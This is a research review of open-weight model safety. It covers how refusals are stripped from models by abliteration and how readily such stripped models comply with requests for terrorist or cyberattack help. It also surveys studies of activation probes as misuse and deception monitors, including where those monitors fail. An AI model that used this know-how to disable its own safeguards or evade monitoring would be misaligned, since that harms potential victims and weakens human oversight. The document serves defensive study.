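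The clearer change is that removing refusals now takes less skill. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards used to be a job for a senior data scientist, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. His company sells safety testing and so gains from concern about the problem, but there are tools that automate the whole process and can finish in minutes. Alice found that one of them has become more popular since February 2026.

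The recipe is easy to automate because the same steps work on many models and nobody has to write or collect training conversations. Fine-tuning shares some of this advantage, since a set of conversations that removes refusals from one model can be reused on the next, and someone could write a simple tool around it. The recipe therefore probably lowered the skill required moderately, from running a training job to running a program.

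People who publish models with refusals removed seem to prefer abliteration. Abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumber those made by other methods, according to research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. This doesn't show how many of these publishers would have used fine-tuning if abliteration had never appeared. Many probably would have, since fine-tuning was already cheap and demand was evidently strong.

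GLM-5.3 is an example of how quickly modified versions of a model can appear. Z.ai launched it on 14 August 2026 and says it held the weights back for two weeks to finish safety evaluation and hardening. Vonk reports that modified versions were online within days of release. By the end of August, a start-up was already selling access to one, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026). The start-up targets developers who find mainstream models too cautious, for instance for security testing, and says its model still won't produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm.

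Paid access removes the need for hardware, which is a bigger obstacle than refusals for the largest models. Such access was rare until recently. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one uncensored model among the 529 it checked on a large marketplace for hosted models. Selling access lets more people use stripped models, but unlike a copy on someone's own machine, a hosted model has an operator who can see what customers ask and turn them away.

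### Side effects

Deleting a refusal direction is meant to leave the rest of the model unchanged. In the 2024 study, it barely changed benchmark scores, except on TruthfulQA. The pattern is the same in a more recent model, a widely downloaded version of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 with refusals removed. It scored 83.8 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 84.4 for the original, a gap small enough to be noise. On TruthfulQA it lost 5.8 or 6.9 percentage points, depending on the scoring method. The direction may also help a model reject false premises, or removing it may make the model more agreeable and so more likely to choose popular but false answers.

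Benchmarks measure what a model can do, but removing refusals might also change what it is inclined to do. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with a simulated investment fund, comparing a Gemma 4 and a Qwen 3 model with a version of each with refusals removed. Each model read the same analysts' briefs and debate about a company on the Warsaw stock exchange, then bet on whether the share price would rise or fall over the following week or weeks. The four models made 21,600 decisions in total, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks with five runs per case.

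The original models never refused the task, so any difference between them and the modified versions is a side effect of the recipe for removing refusals.

| Change from original to stripped | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
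| Share of bets for one week only | −0.2 points | −42 points |

Both stripped models were more optimistic than their originals, by 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen (95 percent confidence intervals). Stated confidence rose in one pair and fell in the other, though Gemma's change was tiny. Both stripped models used fewer words such as "risk" and "doubt" when asked to criticise their own decisions. Their extra optimism didn't make them better investors. In the Gemma pair, for example, the stripped model did better than the original when the market rose and worse when it fell.

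The optimism result deserves the most weight, because Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data. A second prediction, about very low confidence, failed because such confidence appeared in hardly any model's answers. The result for uncertainty words is exploratory, because Fafuła settled on the word list only after the runs. A loss of general competence doesn't explain the shifts. The Qwen versions followed instructions equally well, and the Gemma version with refusals removed was only somewhat less likely to name a concrete event that would change its answer.

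Still, the study covers two models and one task, and both stripped versions came from the same maker, so the shifts could partly reflect how that maker works. Fafuła's checks show how easily such effects arise. The stripped Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła had to discard the first run and repeat it. An earlier pilot had compared versions compressed in different ways, and the cleaner experiment overturned its striking result. People who download a stripped model without such checks get all of these changes together.

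Researchers who study extremism have noticed something similar in conversation. Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR that some abliterated models have a "bubbly persona" and respond enthusiastically to plans for violence. He worries more about this encouragement than about the information the models provide. It is unknown whether this behavior has the same cause as the optimism about share prices, but both suggest that removing refusals changes other behavior too.

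### What stripped models agree to do

The counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism piloted a new benchmark in July 2026. It sent requests for help with terrorist activity to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Two were versions with refusals removed that third parties had published. These two models complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests.

Across all 27 models, only 57 percent of responses were full refusals, and about a third gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. In another 15 percent, the model warned about the danger and then supplied the content anyway. Compliance also depended heavily on wording, ranging from 17 to 42 percent for the same technical content. Someone willing to try a few models may therefore get an answer without using one whose refusals have been removed. Removal makes compliance dependable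 on every subject at once, which matters most where ordinary models refuse most consistently. They declined about 80 percent of requests about explosives, the subject they refused most consistently.

The pilot tested only two stripped models, too few to represent thousands, and the organisation chose them as a worst case. It covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, with one question and one answer each time. The organisation treats its figures as lower bounds because a real user could rephrase or persist. That is reasonable for the ordinary models, but a model that already complies with every request can't comply more often. Compliance also measures only willingness to answer. Graders judged some of the answers accurate and usable, but a high compliance rate alone doesn't establish that the answers would help anyone.

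### How capable are the models underneath?

Removing refusals adds no ability, so the harm a stripped model can do depends on what the original could do. The best measurements of that ability concern cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open and closed models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

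The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. A full-length run cost about $46, compared with $85 for the closed model. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it had many more of them. The simulated networks had no defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

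The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached a similar estimate. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber ability is close to that of a closed model released four months before it, in February 2026.

Neither institute had to remove a model's refusals to get these results. AISI's testers met few refusals and repeated the task when they did. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but none of the ten tasks in which it had to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Removing refusals would therefore change little for such technical work, which defenders also do. It mainly helps someone who wants to state a harmful aim openly or needs such a model to work without interruption.

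AISI warned against using its results to predict whether open models would match the jump in ability that closed models had made in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected defenders. GLM-5.3 came out the following month. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments.

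Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the model, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own. According to Vonk's summary of their figures, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent of cases and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 never succeeded.

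Other evaluators place GLM-5.3 further behind the best closed models. In September, CAISI assessed it as about four months behind on cyber tasks. It scored 61 percent on the browser benchmark, while the best American model scored 100 percent. CAISI gives partial credit and takes the best of three attempts, whereas Anthropic counts only complete exploits. The gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison, and Mythos Preview was no longer new by then. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the leading closed models did better. These findings are all consistent with a lag of around four months.

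Anthropic also measured the effect of removing refusals from GLM-5.3. The model's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests fell from over 90 percent to between 2 and 12 percent, and its performance on science questions didn't drop. In a simulated attack, the modified model complied every time. But attackers could often get the model to comply without removal, since two simpler methods that left the weights alone worked 64 and 92 percent of the time. None of the methods that Fasano and colleagues tried worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place, partly because outsiders can't access those models' weights.

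Vonk points out that Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers see open models as dangerous. CAISI and Irregular reached similar conclusions about the general level of ability, which makes it less likely that this interest distorted the capability results. The result on removing refusals has less independent support. Science questions are also a narrow check of what a model has kept, because they don't test whether the stripped version still attacks a network as well as the original, or whether its judgement has shifted as it did in Fafuła's models.

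### Documented and feared misuse

The documented cases are mostly minor or incomplete. NPR reported on several X accounts whose owners said they had made pornography with abliterated models. In a chat room that supports the Islamic State, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, one user asked how to get a model to help with scam calls, and another recommended a removal tool. This evidence all comes from what people wrote about their own use or plans, and none of it establishes that a model with its refusals removed led to an attack or a successful fraud.

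The evidence of harm involving AI in general is much stronger. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that violent people do turn to AI for help. But they involve at least 11 tools and aren't specific to stripped models, so they can't be attributed to refusal removal.

The larger fears concern weapons of mass destruction and automated cyberattacks. After NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Republican congressman Andy Ogles said that people could use them to destroy lives and build weapons of mass destruction. Such a demonstration is evidence that a model will answer harmful requests and, at most, that it can give accurate information, but building a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

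The record so far is short for cyberattacks, where the measured ability is greatest. On 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert considers this a weakness in the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but victims can take months to discover an intrusion and often can't tell which model, if any, the attacker used.

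Legitimate use is almost as poorly documented. Schwartz mentions catching criminals and security research, and Hunter says that police may use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. Developers can't see how a model is used once it runs on someone else's machine, so the harms and benefits of models with refusals removed remain largely uncounted. Companies that sell access to these models could supply better evidence, because they can see their customers' requests.

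## What have shared directions given to monitors and auditors?

A probe takes little compute to run, but building one takes work. Someone has to collect examples of what it should detect, label them, decide where in the network to read, and test the result. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) points out that developers have to repeat this for every new model and kind of harm. If models share enough structure, developers could do most of this work once. That would also help outside auditors, who may have only a short time with each model.

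Reusing a probe is worthwhile only if it has some advantage over training a new one. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with between 32 and a million labels per model. Errors fell predictably towards a floor as the number of labels grew, and they fell faster in larger models. A developer can use the fitted curves to estimate how good a new probe will be before paying for the labels.

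### Comparing models through shared examples

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid both retraining and fitted maps. They describe each activation by its distance from the activations of a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. The distance between an activation x and an anchor's activation a is the angle between them:

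distance(x, a) = arccos( x · a / (|x| |a|) )

With 300 anchor texts, every activation becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. Each position in the list refers to the same anchor text in every model, so a probe trained on one model's lists can score another model's lists. The second model has to process the anchor texts once, without any labels.

The toy model shows why this works. Take the answered request at (2, 1, 0) as an anchor. The angle between it and the refused request at (5, 1, 4) is 41 degrees. In the twin with turned axes, the two activations become (0, 1, −2) and (4, 1, −5), but the angle is still 41 degrees. Anchors therefore cancel out a rotation without any fitting, though they don't cancel out stretching. In the model that stores the first number at double size, the same angle shrinks to 23 degrees. Separately trained models differ by more than a rotation,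 so we should expect a transferred probe to lose some accuracy.

Bakker and Louizos also join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they do not have to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. Probes that read a single well-chosen layer were not consistently better.

The experiments covered three kinds of task. In the trivia tasks, a probe reads the activations just before the model answers a multiple-choice question and predicts either the option the model will choose or the correct one. In the safety tasks, it reads the model's reply to a prompt and predicts whether Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, would label the exchange unsafe. In the mathematics task, it reads the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicts whether the final answer will be right. The trivia and safety tasks used six Llama, Mistral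 and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The mathematics task used four models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families.

Bakker and Louizos treated each model in turn as the new one. They chose a probe from the other models based on how well it worked on those models, then applied it unchanged to the new model.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC of the model's own probe | AUROC of the transferred probe | Share of above-chance AUROC kept |
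|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: the option the model will choose | 0.995–1.000 | 0.983–0.999 | 99% |
| Trivia: the correct option | 0.937 | 0.896 | 91% |
| Safety: unsafe replies, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Safety: unsafe replies, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Mathematics: whether the answer will be right | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

Averaged within each kind of task, the transferred probes kept at least 85 percent of their above-chance AUROC, with the lowest share on safety tasks. In mathematics, a transferred probe matched the 0.779 AUROC of an ordinary probe trained directly on the new model's activations. The anchors are clearly responsible for the transfer. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and activations of the same length, so ordinary probes can be moved between them unchanged, but these performed at chance when Bakker and Louizos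 tested them.

A probe can work on a much larger model than the one it was trained on. On one trivia set, a probe from the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.960 for the large model's own probe. Researchers could therefore develop a probe on a small model and use it on a larger one in the same family. The large model's probe failed on the small model, though the small model's own probe was weak too.

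The failures are more worrying when the new model's own probe works well. On TruthfulQA questions with two options, probes from every other model performed near chance on Llama 3.2 3B, while a probe trained on that model did well. In mathematics, transferred probes reached 0.524 on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 0.785 for one trained on the model itself. Both models contained the information but arranged it differently. Someone with only the transferred probe could not have noticed this. A small labelled test set from the new model would reveal the failure, so reusing a probe still requires some labels, though fewer.

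Safety probes also weakened on families outside the original pool. On the BeaverTails prompts, they scored 0.792 for OLMo 3, 0.630 for Gemma 3 and 0.575 for GPT-OSS. On Toxic-chat, the scores were 0.876, 0.726 and 0.669, in the same order. The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because only 1 to 5 percent of these newer models' replies were unsafe. Changing the data along with the model lowered the scores of probes trained on BeaverTails, a curated set. They scored only 0.651 on another model's replies to Toxic-chat, which contains real conversations. Probes trained on Toxic-chat scored 0.796 on another model's replies to BeaverTails.

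### Reusing a probe on a model's successors

An easier case is a new model that descends from the old one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, three from the Qwen 2.5 family and one from Llama 3.1. He then applied each probe, without anchors or a map, to two successors of its base model, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by distillation. Distillation here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger model.

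The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words. For example, a safe request about how to kill a Python process has an unsafe counterpart about how to kill a person. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

Distillation had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees, and chat training had rotated it by 17 to 34 degrees. Even so, the probes' performance barely fell. Their AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors. On a second collection of prompts, mostly from the benchmark OR-Bench, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

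Geometry partly explains why such a large turn does so little damage. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two round clouds, a probe would still keep cos 30°, or 87 percent, of the distance between them after a turn of 30 degrees. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98 percent, which in every family was more than the angles predicted. Part of the turn was probably in directions that the probe doesn't use. Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt is longer than average, and found that distillation had turned them by similar amounts. An auditor who sees a safety direction move by 30 degrees therefore can't conclude that the probe has stopped working, or that the training targeted safety.

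The probes' ranking of prompts carried over much better than their cut-offs did. When Tsatsos set each probe's cut-off to catch 90 percent of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. At their default cut-off, they caught 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts and flagged at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29 to 42 percent of benign prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of these benign prompts. The ranking had barely changed there, so scores had probably risen for all prompts. An auditor would therefore need to reset the cut-off for a new model as well as for new data.

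These mistakes suggest that the probes partly detect alarming language. Tsatsos compared them with a classifier that saw only the text of the prompt. On XSTest, where both groups contain alarming words, the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the classifier. On the second collection, their advantage ranged from as little as 0.03 to 0.20. The study covers two base families and one distillation recipe and used only 450 training prompts, so the successful transfer may not extend to heavier retraining.

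### Detecting lies in another family

Auditors would especially like to know when a model asserts something it represents as false, since its output alone may look fine. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) used 48 neutral anchors to transfer a deception probe between small models from three families: Qwen 2.5, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models answered questions about 24 facts, either honestly or falsely as part of a role-play. Probes trained on one family distinguished lies from honest answers in another with a mean AUROC of 0.933.

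The role-play prompts all follow one template and are longer than the plain questions, so a probe could have achieved this result by recognising the kind of prompt. Nyoma tested both explanations. When the probe was trained on role-play lies and tested on lies told in a bluffing game, or the reverse, the mean across families fell to 0.821. The drop is real, but the template can't explain the remaining signal. To equalise length, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler. Transfers between Qwen and SmolLM2 still scored 0.87 to 0.90. Transfers involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, and one fell from 0.96 to nearly zero, which means that the probe ranked honest answers as the lies. Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the filler, so it's unclear whether length or the filler itself caused the failures.

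A more serious limit is that the models lied because a person told them to. Even in the bluffing game, where the model invented the false answer, the prompt asked for deception, and a classifier could have detected that request by reading the prompt. Auditors worry about lies that models tell without such an instruction. Nyoma's result is therefore evidence that models share a representation of playing a deceptive role, but only weak evidence for a lie detector that works across models. The direction also failed to correct lies, as subtracting it from a lying model's activations restored the truth in none of eight cases.

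### What is an alert worth?

AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, while an operator has to choose one and live with the alerts. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 90 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 4,995 of them.

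Of the 5,085 alerts, 90 are correct, or about 1.8 percent. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same detection rate, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 0.09 percent of harmless requests. If one in 20 requests were harmful, nearly half the alerts would be correct with the same monitor.

A small loss of AUROC in transfer can matter more than it appears to. When Bakker and Louizos allowed a 10 percent false-alarm rate and counted how many positive cases the probes caught, the transferred probes fell further behind native ones than they had on AUROC, particularly in the safety tasks. A 10 percent rate is already far too high for blocking requests in ordinary traffic. The kind of traffic also matters. A security firm's staff send many requests that sound dangerous but aren't, and Tsatsos's probes went wrong on requests like these.

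A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful as a first filter that takes little compute. In the example above, it would send about 5 percent of requests, including 90 percent of the harmful ones, to a slower and more accurate check. Probes suit this job because they read activations the model computes anyway. But such a filter has to catch things the model would not have refused by itself.

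### Do monitors catch more than refusals do?

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. It treated each model's refusals as a detector's alerts, then set every monitor's cut-off so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. This prevented a monitor from scoring better simply by flagging more prompts.

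The test used 2,248 requests with misleading wording. Some harmful requests contained slang, misspellings or a respectable-sounding justification, and some harmless ones contained violent words or looked like attempts to trick the model. The typical model refused 4.5 percent of the harmless requests and 32 percent of the harmful ones.

Each of the 38 monitors reads activations either at the end of the user's request or at the last position before the reply begins. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues distinguished harmfulness from refusal and found harmfulness represented at the end of the request. They built a monitor called Latent Guard that reads activations there, meant to catch harmful requests even when the model complies with them.

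| Detector | Harmful prompts caught at equal false alarms |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe with 4,000 labels, end of the request | 31% |
| Latent Guard's method, just before the reply | 44% |
| Word-count classifier, text only | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier, text only | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, text only | 40% |

At the end of the request, the monitors did no better than the models' refusals or a text classifier trained on the same examples. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe caught 36 percent, but it did clearly better than the refusals in only two models and clearly worse in two others.

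Monitors applied just before the reply could do better, so Mishra and colleagues examined what they were detecting. They took pairs of models and used only prompts that one model refused and the other answered. A monitor that judges the prompt gives similar scores in both models, so it can't match both decisions, whereas a monitor that detects each model's plan to refuse can. They measured this with a statistic that is zero for a monitor that judges only the prompt. On the reworded requests, the statistic was at most 0.15 for every monitor applied at the end of the request and 0.42 for Latent Guard's method applied just before the reply.

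The 38 monitors fell into two groups. Those with a value of 0.25 or more beat the refusals by 4 to 10 percentage points, and those with a value of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points. The better monitors thus mostly measured how close a model was to refusing. They could detect harmful requests that the model almost refused, but they missed those it readily answered.

Even that gain may be overstated. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. When they checked 135 replies that had counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, cleaned-up or unusually worded refusals, so the monitors got credit for catching prompts that the model had already handled.

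In some cases, monitors did better than refusals. Refusals caught fewer than 5 percent of harmful requests that came with a respectable-sounding justification, while some monitors at the end of the request caught up to 26 percent. Probes trained on enough labels also raised far fewer false alarms than refusals did on harmless requests containing violent words. But with its cut-off set for those requests, a linear probe flagged 59 percent of the harmless prompts that looked like tricks, compared with 4 percent for refusals.

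The results are a serious problem for probes like those of Tsatsos, which read the end of a prompt. They apply less directly to Bakker and Louizos's safety probes, which read the model's reply for harm that has already happened. Mishra and colleagues tested only simple probes at two positions, and more elaborate ones might find a judgement spread across the text.

Text classifiers already work on any model without anchors, maps or access to activations, which weakens the portability argument for shared directions. Bakker and Louizos's safety probes learned from Llama Guard's labels, so they approximate a classifier that an operator could run directly. The probes' main advantage is that they add almost no compute. Access to activations should help more where the text reveals little, as with a lie or a wrong answer halfway through a calculation.

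The distinction between judgement and plan also matters for models that don't refuse. A monitor that reads the plan to refuse can detect little in these models. But Mishra and colleagues mention a study by Llorente-Saguer in which a direction for harmful intent survived abliteration, so a company that hosts such a model might still be able to monitor requests by reading that direction.

### Keeping a model in character

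Defenders can also use directions to change a model's behaviour, and the best-known recent example concerns persona. Chat models normally speak as a helpful assistant but can slip into other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. A model's Assistant Axis is its average activation when it speaks as its usual assistant self, minus its average over the roles.

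The three models organise these roles in much the same way. In each, the main line of variation runs from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the roles' positions along it correlate at more than 0.92 between any two models. But Lu and colleagues computed the axis separately for each model, so they reused only the procedure between families. They tested transfer only between closely related models, using the axes from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the matching base models. The base models then more often described themselves as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants.

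Conversations about coding kept the models close to the assistant end. Emotional conversations and discussions about the model's own nature moved them away from it, and harmful replies became more common further along. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a floor τ under the model's score along the axis v, a vector of length 1:

h ← h + v · max(τ − v · h, 0)

If an activation h already scores at least τ, the maximum is zero and h stays the same. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the score to τ. Lu and colleagues call this activation capping. In the toy model, with a floor of 3 along (0.6, 0, 0.8), the new request at (2, 7, 1) scores 2.0 and moves to (2.6, 7, 1.8), which scores 3.0. A request that scores 6.2 doesn't move. Ordinary steering shifts every activation, including those that need no correction.

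Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that use a persona to elicit harmful answers. Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the attacks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time across three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed after a cut of that size. The researchers also chose the settings by their results on these same tests, so the 60 percent figure may be too high. In replayed conversations with simulated users in distress, the capped models suggested contact with other people where the original models had encouraged isolation. None of the models was a reasoning model or among the most capable of its time.

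### Moving a correction to other models

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) transferred a steering direction from a language model to an image generator with a different architecture. They used 1,000 matched pairs of unsafe and safe descriptions to compute the direction from unsafe to safe in the language model. They then used 27,000 harmless texts to fit a map from the language model to the image generator, and added the translated direction to the generator as it generated images. Nobody had to show the generator unsafe material, which some organisations can't or don't want to handle.

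The table gives results for a direction from Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell shows the share of images that either of two detectors flagged as unsafe, followed by FID, a measure of how much the images for harmless captions differ from a reference set. Lower is better for both.

| Steering | Flux.1 Schnell | Qwen-Image | Z-Image Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% / 29.2 | 38.4% / 31.5 | 30.4% / 31.7 |
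| The generator's own direction | 8.5% / 35.3 | 16.3% / 34.6 | 9.1% / 42.1 |
| Llama's direction, linear map | 11.0% / 35.5 | 17.1% / 33.9 | 10.5% / 42.2 |
| Llama's direction, rotation only | 3.8% / 34.4 | 8.7% / 43.1 | 0.2% / 73.5 |
| Random direction | 28.1% / 31.8 | 22.2% / 42.1 | 17.1% / 45.8 |

With a linear map, the imported direction worked almost as well as the generator's own and reduced image quality by a similar amount. A map restricted to rotation removed more unsafe images but badly damaged Z-Image's output. Random directions also reduced unsafe images considerably in two of the generators, apparently because they spoiled the pictures, so part of any reduction in those two may come from disturbance alone. Poppi and colleagues steered the part of each generator that processes the prompt, which is itself a text model, so the step from text to images is smaller than it sounds.

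Repairs to the weights can be reused only among closely related models. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. The researchers weakened the safe behaviour of a copy of the original model, then trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, to restore it. The same adapter can be added to every later version of that model. Each part of the adapter fits a particular layer, so it works only with a matching architecture, and the researchers built a separate adapter for each of their five models.

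Each adapter was tested on versions of its model fine-tuned for four tasks. On average, harmful requests succeeded 32.2 percent of the time with the original models, 39.9 percent after fine-tuning, and 28.4 percent when the adapter was added to the fine-tuned models. Accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 90 percent. The adapter's benefit ranged from 4.4 percentage points in Llama 3 to 21.5 in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model.

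SafeGene adjusts the strength of the adapter in each layer using a few safety examples for the new task. This step seems almost optional, since leaving it out raised attack success rates by only 1 to 1.6 points in Qwen 2.5 7B, on the one benchmark where the researchers tested this. The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparison because they depend heavily on the judge. The main judge, a small moderation model, counted about 43 percent of attacks on the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B as successful. A second judge counted 80 successes in a sample of 2,400 replies, or about 3 percent, and only 11 once the adapter was in place.

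## Does portability help attackers more than defenders?

A method that works on many models saves the same work whether people use it to remove refusals or to detect misuse. Most of the advantages attackers have with open-weight models would remain even if every model handled refusal in its own way. Attackers need only one capable model, nobody can make them run a monitor, and nobody can repair a copy they have already downloaded. How much portability adds to the danger depends on what attackers could do without it.

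### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing open models by their marginal risk, which is the extra risk they create compared with a baseline such as closed models or web search. For example, an open model that supplies facts about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

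The test has six steps. Applied to the common recipe for removing refusals, it gives roughly these answers:

| Step | Question | Answer for the common recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse it, and how? | Someone who has a model's weights and wants it to comply with harmful requests |
| Existing risk | What could that person do without it? | Fine-tune the refusals away cheaply, or look for wording that the model accepts |
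| Existing defences | What already stands in the way? | Refusal training, which fine-tuning also defeats; checks by hosting companies; defences outside the model, such as software patches and policing |
| Marginal risk | What does the recipe add? | It takes less skill, so more people probably succeed |
| New defences | How easily can defenders respond? | They can't change released weights, but they can change future models and protect likely targets |
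| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | That many people who use the recipe would otherwise have fine-tuned |

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. When the question is whether developers should release weights at all, the baseline is a world without open models, and every stripped model adds some risk. When the question is whether developers should make their models less alike, the baseline is a world in which people can download open models and fine-tune them. A stripped model then adds risk only if nobody would have made it by fine-tuning, and the marginal risk looks moderate at most.

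Kapoor and colleagues used the test to grade seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools, and defenders could use open models too and have better access to their own systems. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models can learn to depict a particular person, and once someone shares a model trained to do this, people without expertise can use it.

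Stripped language models spread the same way as those image models but cause harm less directly. A fake image hurts someone as soon as it circulates, whereas attack code still has to get past a target's defences. The low rating for software flaws also dates from early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which an attacker had used an open model to find them. They gave that rating assuming that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift dramatically as models improved. Open models can now build complete exploits, so the analysis needs to be redone before anyone relies on it.

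Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of release and covers only known kinds of misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend comparing each new release with existing tools and closed models, but they warn that releases that each look acceptable can still add up to a large increase in risk. For instance, if each of 20 releases raised the risk by 2 percent, the total would rise by 49 percent. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which develops the GLM models and so has an interest in open release.

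### What a shared method saves

A simple cost model makes the comparison between attackers and defenders more exact. Suppose that developing a method takes F = 100 hours, that applying it to one model takes c = 1 hour, and that someone wants to cover M = 20 models. These numbers are invented. If one method works on every model, the total is

F + Mc = 100 + 20 × 1 = 120 hours

If each model needs its own method, the total is

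M(F + c) = 20 × (100 + 1) = 2,020 hours

The shared method saves (M − 1)F = 1,900 hours, or 94 percent. The formula doesn't depend on what the method is used for, so a team that removes refusals from 20 models saves as much time as a team that builds monitors for them.

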